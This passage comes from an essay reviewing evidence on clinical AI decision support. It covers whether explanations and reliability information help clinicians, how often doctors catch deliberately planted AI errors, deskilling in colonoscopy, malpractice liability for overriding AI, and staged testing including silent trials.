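| Jabbour, ordinary model | 457 | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Jabbour, biased model | 457 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Chanda 2024, skin images | 116 | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Neurosurgeons, brain MRI | 35 | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Chanda 2025, skin images | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Results were better with the explanation in every comparison, so explanations may well help a little. But the AI's answer helped much more. In the 2024 skin study, the answer added about six points and the explanation added one. For the neurosurgeons, the answer added five points and the heat map less than one.

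Some of the more impressive results come from experiments that could not have detected harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* includes only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, and lists this as a limitation.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment on written and visual explanations, accurate explanations misled participants into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. Participants did better when the AI and its explanation were both right or both wrong. An accurate description of a shadow on the lung, for instance, can make a wrong diagnosis of that shadow more credible. Making explanations more accurate without improving the diagnoses could therefore make errors harder to catch.

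It is also unclear which clinicians benefit from explanations. In the 2024 skin study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from them, but the 2025 study found no such link. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 223 physicians, marking the relevant area on a chest X-ray made internal and emergency medicine doctors more accurate but did not clearly help radiologists.

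### Clinical wording and language-model rationales

Critics of SHAP charts often say the problem is presentation, because a bar labelled with a laboratory value tells a busy surgeon very little. Hur and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a model that predicts how much blood a patient will need during chest surgery. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 surgeons and physicians worked through written cases in three formats: the prediction alone, the prediction with a SHAP chart, and the prediction with the chart and a clinical explanation. Trust, satisfaction and acceptance were significantly higher with the clinical explanation than in either of the other formats.

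For our breathless man, this would mean adding a sentence explaining why a fever with low oxygen points towards pneumonia. Clinicians are evidently more willing to act on advice in that form. But accepting advice is good only when the advice is right, and the survey reports no effect on whether their decisions were correct. The added sentence also makes the explanation more plausible without making the SHAP values any more faithful to the model.

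Language models can write such sentences for every patient at little cost. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade report, describes an experiment in which radiologists received advice from GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, with brief justifications, and a third saw a detailed step-by-step rationale. The researchers left in GPT-4's errors and fabrications, as they would be in ordinary use.

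The radiologists with the step-by-step rationale performed best overall. This result is more encouraging than most of those for heat maps, perhaps because a radiologist can check each step against the image. But overall accuracy does not show whether the rationale helped when GPT-4 was wrong. A newer model will probably make fewer mistakes, but the rationales it gives for wrong answers may be more persuasive.

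AICare combines several kinds of explanation: how a patient's risk has changed over time, which factors contributed most, and a recommendation written by a language model. Zhu and colleagues tested it with 16 clinicians, who reported less mental effort and more confidence when they used it. Their diagnostic accuracy was about the same with or without it. The experiment tested the whole system, so we can't tell whether the explanations caused the reported drop in effort.

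In the same study, senior clinicians used the screen to examine the data and challenge the AI's conclusions, while junior clinicians interacted with it less and used it mainly to organise their own analysis. Junior clinicians may need more protection from a wrong explanation than senior ones do, yet they appear less likely to investigate it.

No explanation format seems best for every purpose. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used three kinds of explanation while judging how far a cancer had spread. They most trusted the kind that most resembled clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort. Another kind helped them check individual tumours, but did not let them check how the software had combined its findings into a stage.

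### Trust, acceptance and accuracy

In these experiments, explanations improved clinicians' attitudes more than their decisions. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, but barely changed their accuracy.

Explanations don't even have a consistent effect on clinicians' trust in AI. A 2024 review led by Rosenbacke, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported more trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could go up or down depending on the explanation. Clear, brief and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complicated or contradictory ones could lower it.

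Much of this evidence is weak. Four of the ten studies had fewer than 25 participants, including one with two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many took part. The largest was a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan about their willingness to use AI that comes with explanations. The reviewers rated the risk of bias in all ten studies as moderate or higher.

Gambetti and colleagues' survey shows the same weakness in a larger group of studies. It covers 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations of clinical AI, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians. Experiments this small can detect strong opinions about a display but will usually miss a change of two or three points in accuracy. The survey classifies clinicians' perceptions as positive in about two-thirds of the studies and neutral in the rest. The studies classified as positive include Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study,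 in which accuracy did not significantly improve.

One experiment in the survey gave clinicians several kinds of explanation for neurological cases, including decision trees, probability scores and similar cases. They rated decision trees the easiest to understand, but higher ratings for explainability were associated with worse performance. In a study of heart-rhythm risk, explanations made clinicians more confident but did not change their decisions.

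Explanations can also make clinicians more likely to accept an AI's recommendations without helping them identify the incorrect ones. Rosenbacke's review describes a study that found this among 41 physicians and pharmacists who were approving chemotherapy prescriptions. Participants skipped long or repetitive explanations, and several were reluctant to use the tool at all because of the effort involved.

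Lower trust is sometimes the better result. Jackson and colleagues also counted ten studies of how explanations affect attitudes. Trust or similar attitudes rose in four, fell in three and did not change in three. In two of the studies, trust fell when the AI explained incorrect advice. A useful explanation should lower trust when the advice is wrong, but this would look like a failure if judged by average trust alone.

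### The AI's record on similar cases

Another approach is to tell clinicians how likely the AI is to be right, without explaining its reasoning. For the man with suspected pneumonia, the screen might show that the model is right for 85% of patients overall but only 60% of those who resemble him. The doctor would then have a reason to check his case more carefully.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends this approach for physicians based on a controlled study with 272 participants. It reports that stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, while giving its performance on similar past cases did. The study's details match those of an experiment that several of the same researchers published a year earlier in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). The participants in that experiment were not clinicians. They were US adults recruited through Prolific,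 an online panel, and they guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers chose this task partly because it requires no expert knowledge.

To produce the record on similar cases, the researchers first trained a model to predict income, then trained a second, simpler model on where the first had been right and wrong. The second model grouped people with similar characteristics, and the screen showed how often the first model had been right about people in the same group. Each participant judged 40 people, and the AI was wrong about eight of them.

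| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Answer and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Answer and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Both also did slightly better than the AI's own 80%, so they met the tougher standard of outperforming both people alone and the AI alone. But the record on similar cases helped no more than an ordinary confidence score, which most models can produce without a second model. The group without AI also took part in a separate batch, so participants were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

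Showing participants the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it more often but did not clearly improve their answers. This makes sense because a figure like "right 80% of the time" is the same for every case, so it can't help them decide when to disagree. Information about the particular case can help, but only if it is reliable.

Behzad and colleagues tested this by choosing the AI's eight errors so that the confidence score and the AI's record on similar cases were suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. When the figures were low, participants who saw either one had about 40 to 45% lower odds of following the wrong answer than those who saw the answer alone. When the figures were high, the odds were almost three times as high with the confidence score and almost twice as high with the record on similar cases.

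*Beyond Confidence Scores* describes the record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results support this only in comparison with confidence scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the record on similar cases made these errors worse.

The method will probably also work less well on hospital wards. Participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, so they could work out how far to trust the numbers. Clinicians often wait weeks for a diagnosis to become clear, or never find out. Participants in every group reported much the same understanding of the AI. *Beyond Confidence Scores* takes this as a sign that people learn when to rely on a system from experience rather than explanation. If so, telling clinicians promptly how each case turned out may be as important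 as showing them the numbers.

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), which used tasks such as judging credit risk, also found that people were slightly more accurate when they saw the uncertainty of each prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. Their confidence also matched their accuracy best when they had this information. Showing clinicians an AI's record on similar cases deserves a trial, but the evidence for it so far comes from people estimating incomes.

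### Reasons to explain that do not depend on accuracy

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments are the wrong test because they only cover doctors making a single diagnosis in a few minutes. The team that checks a model before launch, the staff who investigate an error, and the patient might also use explanations.

Explanations have a good record as a way to check models. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the well-known example of a model that estimates the risk of death from pneumonia to help a hospital decide whom to admit. The model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in its training data only because the hospital had sent them to intensive care for aggressive treatment. A doctor who used the score to send such patients home would deny them the treatment that had lowered their risk.

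An accuracy test on that hospital's records could miss the problem, because the asthma patients in the records did survive more often. A list of feature attributions would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and almost any doctor would ask why. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives another example, an intensive care mortality model in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. Such a model could perform well for years and then fail if the hospital changed its chaplaincy service.

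This seems to conflict with Jabbour's trial, in which a biased model misled clinicians even when they saw heat maps that exposed the bias. But an auditor is looking for faults in the model and can compare hundreds of explanations, while a clinician has one patient to diagnose. If bone is highlighted on every X-ray from patients over 80, an auditor can spot a pattern that may look like noise to a clinician reading one X-ray. Explanations may therefore do more good when a few trained people use them than when every clinician sees them.

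Ghassemi and colleagues argue that thorough testing can establish whether a model is reliable without the problems that explanations bring. In response, Chanda and colleagues agree that testing is important, but think that doctors also need to see a system's reasons to be justified in trusting it. The asthma example supports using both, since testing measures how often a model is wrong and an explanation can reveal that it is right for a reason that will not last.

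Explanations may also help with reporting errors. A developer can act on "the score jumped because of a mistyped potassium result" more easily than on "the score was wrong." *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of software that scores disease severity on chest X-rays, argues that explanations are critical when a tool behaves unexpectedly, because they let users identify what may have caused the prediction. The physicians in the study liked being able to switch the heat map on and off. The study gathered their views of a design, so whether such displays lead to more or better error reports remains untested.

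The patients' rights argument for explanations does not depend on whether they improve performance. A patient whom a hospital sends home partly because of a score has an interest in knowing why and in being able to point out if the reason does not apply. European data-protection law, as Chanda and colleagues read it, requires that users be able to interpret decisions based on algorithms. Faithfulness matters more here than it does for diagnosis, because a patient given a plausible reason that played no part in the score has been misinformed and may challenge the wrong thing.

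### What clinicians say they need

Health professionals in the review by Liu and colleagues wanted to know the reasons for a particular result, how certain it was, and what had happened in similar cases. The last two are similar to the reliability information that Behzad and colleagues tested.

More recent work suggests that some clinicians want practical guidance rather than an account of the model. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next within their existing routines. The clinicians' needs varied with their role and the clinical situation. For the man with suspected pneumonia, his clinician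 might prefer "repeat the X-ray if his oxygen level has not improved by the evening" to a chart of SHAP values.

Sixteen interviews cannot establish what clinicians in general want, but a larger study had similar findings. Gambetti and colleagues describe research with 112 clinicians and developers on a tool that predicts a complication of bleeding around the brain. Developers cared most about being able to interpret the model, while clinicians cared about whether its output made clinical sense. The clinicians' preference is understandable, but it favours explanations that sound plausible over those that accurately reflect how the model reached its output. This exposes clinicians to the errors that *Fool Me Once?* describes.

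The Dutch clinicians also learned about AI systems by trying them out in practice. They largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. Better explanations would not solve that problem, because a doctor who suspects from an explanation that a score is wrong still needs to know whom to tell and whether she will be supported if she acts on her own judgment.

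## Can clinicians catch the AI's errors, and what helps them?

Doctors can act on a wrong AI score only if they suspect it is wrong, and often they don't. Hospital records are a poor way to measure how often doctors miss these errors, because errors may be rare and nobody may ever establish the right answer. Researchers therefore make an AI wrong on purpose and count how many of its errors clinicians override.

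Clinicians also missed automated errors before current AI. Electrocardiogram machines have long printed an automatic reading beside the heart trace. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, describes a study of readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research on mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule 33% to 48% of wrong advice.

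### An AI that gradually failed

A system that has worked well for months can also break down without warning. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. With an AI's help, 48 German-speaking participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents, who practise under supervision.

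The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. The recordings came in four stages of ten. The AI gave the right answer for nine recordings in the first stage, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. The last stage contained an extra clue, because the on-screen picture of the sound came from a different recording. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

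In the first stage, participants' final answers were right 81.5% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. In the second and third stages, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people judging the same sounds unaided. In the last stage, the AI was always wrong. Participants correctly overrode it 58.3% of the time and accepted its errors the other 42%.

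Few of them realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and 18 reported one when the researchers asked directly about changes. A clinician can evidently override many separate errors without seeing a pattern in them, so a hospital that relies on its doctors to report malfunctions may not learn of one.

Simple arithmetic suggests why people might keep deferring to the AI. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The doctor would expect only the AI to be right in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases, and only the doctor to be right in 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. On those figures, the AI would be right in six out of seven disagreements, so a sensible doctor would usually defer. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 60%, the figures become 12% and 32%,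 and the doctor would be right in nearly three-quarters of disagreements. The right policy depends on the AI's current accuracy, which the participants did not know.

The doctors did have some evidence of the AI's accuracy, because they could see how often they disagreed with it. On these assumptions, a doctor would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two of every ten recordings, with a 60% accurate AI on about four, and with an AI that is always wrong on eight. But a doctor could easily attribute the rise from two to four to a run of difficult cases.

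Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, which could have made the task harder than real work, but they also had no competing demands on their attention, which could have made it easier. Few real systems fall from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. The stages always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. Schlicker and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the mismatched pictures in the last stage from the effect of the wrong answers. But the pictures are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because participants who judged first saw the same pictures and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly.

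### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors sometimes see whether a patient recovers, which is better evidence than their own impression of a recording. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether such evidence helps doctors correct a wrong AI. They recruited doctors through the online panel Prolific for two experiments on an invented disease and an unproven drug, and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed the attention checks.

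Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and half "lowly sensitive", but the labels had no bearing on recovery. The participant chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

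| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

It was reasonable to follow the labels at first, as participants had no other information. But a typical participant in the first experiment treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 19 recover, and treated about 17 of the others and saw 12 recover. In both groups, 70% of treated patients recovered, yet participants still rated the drug as more effective in the first group. With real patients, following the labels would have done harm, because at those treatment rates about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 48% of the others, purely because doctors withheld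 a useful drug from more of the second group.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that the labels affected what participants saw. Someone who gives the drug mostly to patients expected to benefit will see many treated patients get well and few untreated ones for comparison. In the second experiment, this made a useless drug look effective. However, people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the researchers did not include a group without labels, so only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups can be attributed to the AI.

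Only the first experiment measured participants' attitudes to AI, and they made no clear difference to how participants treated patients. A hospital therefore probably cannot protect itself by assigning oversight to sceptics. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to practice, because real doctors would know more about each patient and might trust the labels less if told that the system was experimental.

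### Judging first

Cognitive forcing requires clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may look for findings that confirm it. Recording her own judgment first makes her examine the case and gives her an answer to compare with the AI's.

The heart-sound trial was designed to test this, and judging first did not help. In the last stage, participants who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The two groups' results across the four stages differed significantly, but each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely. A rough calculation from that variation suggests that the 12.5-point gap in the last stage could be due to chance. The trial does not support judging first as a safeguard, but it is only weak evidence that it does harm.

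The participants who judged first started with reasonable answers and then abandoned some of them. Over the four stages, their unaided accuracy held steady, but their confidence in their own answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed. Cognitive forcing can help clinicians notice that they disagree with the AI, but they still have to work out who is right.

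In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues reported a better result, with cognitive forcing reducing over-reliance on AI among members of the public. Schlicker and colleagues call for more research on cognitive forcing in realistic settings, including image reading, treatment planning and work by clinicians trained for their oversight role.

Having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's answer has other uses, even if it does not improve accuracy. A hospital that stores the first judgment can see when the AI changed a clinician's mind, which it cannot tell from ordinary logs. Regular practice at judging without the AI may also help clinicians keep their skills. However, it takes more time, because they have to consider every case twice.

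### Training

Training should help if clinicians accept an AI's wrong advice because they don't know what kinds of errors it makes. A clinician who has learned that a language model can invent a finding may check the patient's notes for it.

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. About 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

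Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with unaltered advice, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was about twice the average. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, but this matters little to the result because the researchers chose the errors.

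The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training are still vulnerable to flawed AI advice. It doesn't show that training is useless, because all of them had received it. A direct test would give the same flawed advice to trained and untrained physicians. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have alone.

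*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when the physicians are also trained in AI. But trained physicians might only be making better use of good advice, which is a different skill from catching bad advice.

Clinical experience offers some protection against the AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, little better than inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists did considerably better but still got more than half of those images wrong. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no difference.

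Practice on known errors might teach more than a lecture. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a talk on AI's limitations with a chatbot exercise. Such an exercise can include planted mistakes and correct the student immediately, whereas a doctor on a ward may never discover that she accepted an AI's mistake.

### Warnings

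Unlike a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, warnings about particular cases can direct a busy clinician's attention to the cases most likely to need it.

A warning of this kind produced the most encouraging result of any remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, inserted deliberately. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, the average rating that three language models from different families had given the recommendation, shown as a number with a red, amber or green light.

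Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9 points). That is about half the loss that Qazi and colleagues measured from flawed advice, although the two trials used different models and participants. Physicians saw both parts of the warning together, so the trial can't show which part helped. The case-by-case rating is more likely to have helped, since only information about the particular case clearly improved people's answers in Behzad and colleagues' income-guessing experiment. The heart-sound trial even suggests that a high overall figure can be harmful once it is out of date.

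The warning may have looked more helpful than it would be with real errors, because the researchers inserted mistakes that ChatGPT had not made. Three other models would probably rate many of these as implausible. When a model makes its own mistake, others trained on similar data may make the same one and give it a green light. A trial with naturally occurring errors would show how much of the benefit remains. The warning also helps only if clinicians act on it, and some in Kenya did not always respond to red alerts.

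### A second reader

A second reader can catch errors that the first misses. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians override 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. One clinician therefore catches 40 errors. If two clinicians review every case independently and either can object, they catch 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the errors, or 64. They also dispute 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the AI's right answers, or about 88 cases. Someone then has to settle about 152 disputes, and both clinicians miss the remaining 36 errors.

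The calculation assumes that the two clinicians catch errors independently. If both see the same wrong advice, it may mislead them in the same way, and the second adds much less. The Dratsch experiment gives good reason to expect this, since a wrong suggestion misled most readers at every level of experience. A second reader is therefore likely to be more useful if they read the case before seeing either the AI's answer or their colleague's.

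Schlicker, Vinas, Qazi and their colleagues all studied clinicians working alone, so their experiments did not measure how many errors a second clinician would have caught. The closest test is the traffic-light trial, in which three other models had a role much like a second clinician's. Software is far cheaper than a second doctor and can check every case, but it works well as a second check only if it makes different mistakes from the first system.

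Schlicker and colleagues also recommend checks by the hospital and the developer, who can compare results across many patients. A doctor could easily miss a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, which means one extra error in ten cases. A check of 1,000 cases with known answers would show 100 extra errors.

### Why errors may become harder to catch

Clinicians using AI every day may catch a smaller share of its errors than people in these experiments did, partly because they will see errors less often. The AI was wrong in half of the heart-sound cases and in half of the cases given to Qazi's flawed-advice group. If a system is right 98% of the time, a clinician who reviews 50 outputs a day sees an average of one error a day. She gets little practice at spotting errors, and because the outputs are usually right, checking them can seem unnecessary. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024),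 in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, therefore warn against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe.

The errors may also become more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that language models' fluent, assured writing could make automation bias more likely, but it identified no study that had tested this directly.

Clinicians may also lose some of the skill they need to check the AI. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to later develop or die from bowel cancer.

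In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced such software. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, HMP Global Learning Network reports, and the confidence interval for the six-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 points. An analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex still linked exposure to AI with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma.

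This was an observational before-and-after study, and it had no comparison group of centres without AI. Differences between patients that the analysis missed, or a heavier workload for the doctors, could therefore explain the result. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the software's help. Budzyń and colleagues write of an effect on doctors' "behaviour", and a reply to the journal by Levartovsky and Kopylov cites earlier research on automation bias. The distinction matters in practice because doctors might recover a habit of careful searching fairly quickly but need retraining to recover a lost skill.

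A doctor whose unaided detection has declined is less able to catch the software's errors, and less able to manage without it if it fails. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised the argument that nobody should mind if doctors and AI together find more cancers, but replied that a biased AI without effective supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

Other studies have not found the same decline. Okumura and colleagues studied long-term use of detection software and reported that detection held up without evidence of deskilling. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those trained conventionally, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. *Learning and deskilling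 effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), a Norwegian trial, states that evidence is scarce on whether doctors gain or lose skill over time. Budzyń's result is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI generally makes them worse.

### The legal cost of disagreeing

A clinician who thinks the AI is wrong may still hesitate to override it, because a patient's lawyer could later point out that the software had been right. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported for Axios on research that tested this legal risk with mock jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

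Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants read about two radiologists facing lawsuits, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing a lung abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made errors.

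In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it. In the lung case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. The radiologist made the same mistake in each version of a case, so the difference came from what the AI had reported.

Jurors were more lenient toward radiologists when told the AI's error rate. Among jurors who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, learning how often its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Knowing the error rate also made jurors less likely to blame radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

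These results give radiologists a reason to follow up anything the AI flags. If a radiologist dismisses a flag that turns out to be right, a jury may treat her more harshly than if there had been no AI. If she orders another scan for a false alarm, the patient and the insurer bear most of the cost. Bernstein worries about such "defensive medicine". It would lower *o* in the earlier formula for false alarms, because clinicians would act on flags they believed to be wrong. It would not help them find abnormalities the AI had missed.

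A follow-up experiment found that a radiologist's workflow can also affect blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without AI and then again with it. Radiology Business points out that hospitals often buy AI to save time, and a second reading uses up some of that time. The result also gives hospitals a legal motive to have clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's, though this step did not make participants in the heart-sound trial more accurate.

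Mock jurors' verdicts on a short written case are a limited guide to how real courts would decide. A real jury hears expert witnesses and debates its verdict, and Bettelheim reports that there are few established precedents. The radiologist was also wrong in every version of these cases, so the experiments measure the penalty for a mistaken override but not the harm that correct overrides prevent. Still, doctors may act on what they expect a jury to do.

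The law could place more of the responsibility for AI errors on hospitals and vendors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that, in an Alabama case over a patient's death, a court did not hold the developer of heart-screening software liable because its licence left final decisions to doctors. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI harms patients despite being used as intended, and to make hospitals and vendors responsible for harmful errors by systems that doctors are required to use. The association points out that a physician may be unable to verify the data behind a recommendation, such as incomplete laboratory results. Protecting doctors this way would be fair when they could not have detected the error, but it would also weaken their legal incentive to look for errors they could detect.

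## How much testing should come before use, and should it depend on risk?

Clinicians miss many of an AI's errors, so a hospital needs to find as many as it can before the AI affects patients. Reviewers and regulators recommend testing in stages, and testing more when a system could do more harm. Later stages generally cost more but can expose problems that earlier ones could not.

### The stages of testing

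A developer usually starts with a retrospective test, running the model on old records that were not used to train it. This shows whether the model works on new cases. But the records often come from the same hospitals as the training data, so a good result may not carry over to other hospitals.

A hospital can repeat the test on its own records. The model may be less accurate there, but the results can also be worse simply because the condition is rarer. Suppose a sepsis model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it alerts for 80% of patients who have sepsis, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it doesn't alert for 90% of patients without sepsis. The table shows what happens among 1,000 patients at two hospitals.

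| Share of patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (50 patients) | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 2% (20 patients) | 16 | 98 | 14% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the same sensitivity and specificity for the model to both hospitals, but staff at the second have to answer about seven alerts to find one case of sepsis, twice as many as at the first. Nurses who learn that about six in seven alerts are false have good reason to take later alerts less seriously.

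Even tests on a hospital's own old records can mislead, because live data may arrive late, incomplete or in a different format. A silent trial, the hidden run on current patients described earlier, checks for these problems. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model read ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that often resolves by itself but sometimes needs surgery.

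The model had an AUC of 0.90 in the retrospective test but 0.50 in the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged all 523 kidney scans in the silent trial as needing surgery.

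The AUC was low mainly because the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, since the new infants were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised it to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans, where its AUC was 0.91.

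Doctors would soon have noticed a model that flagged every kidney, but they would probably have missed a format problem that lowered its accuracy by only a few points. The second silent trial also showed how many false alarms to expect. The repaired model flagged about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys and roughly 290 of the 636 that were not obstructed, or about four false flags for every correct one.

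In a silent trial, no clinician acts on the system's output, so the trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to it. To find out, a hospital can run a supervised pilot, in which a few clinicians use the system while someone watches closely for problems. A pilot might reveal that alerts arrive during shift changes, or that doctors read a score of 60 as a 60% risk when it means something else. It is too small to detect rare harms or an effect on survival.

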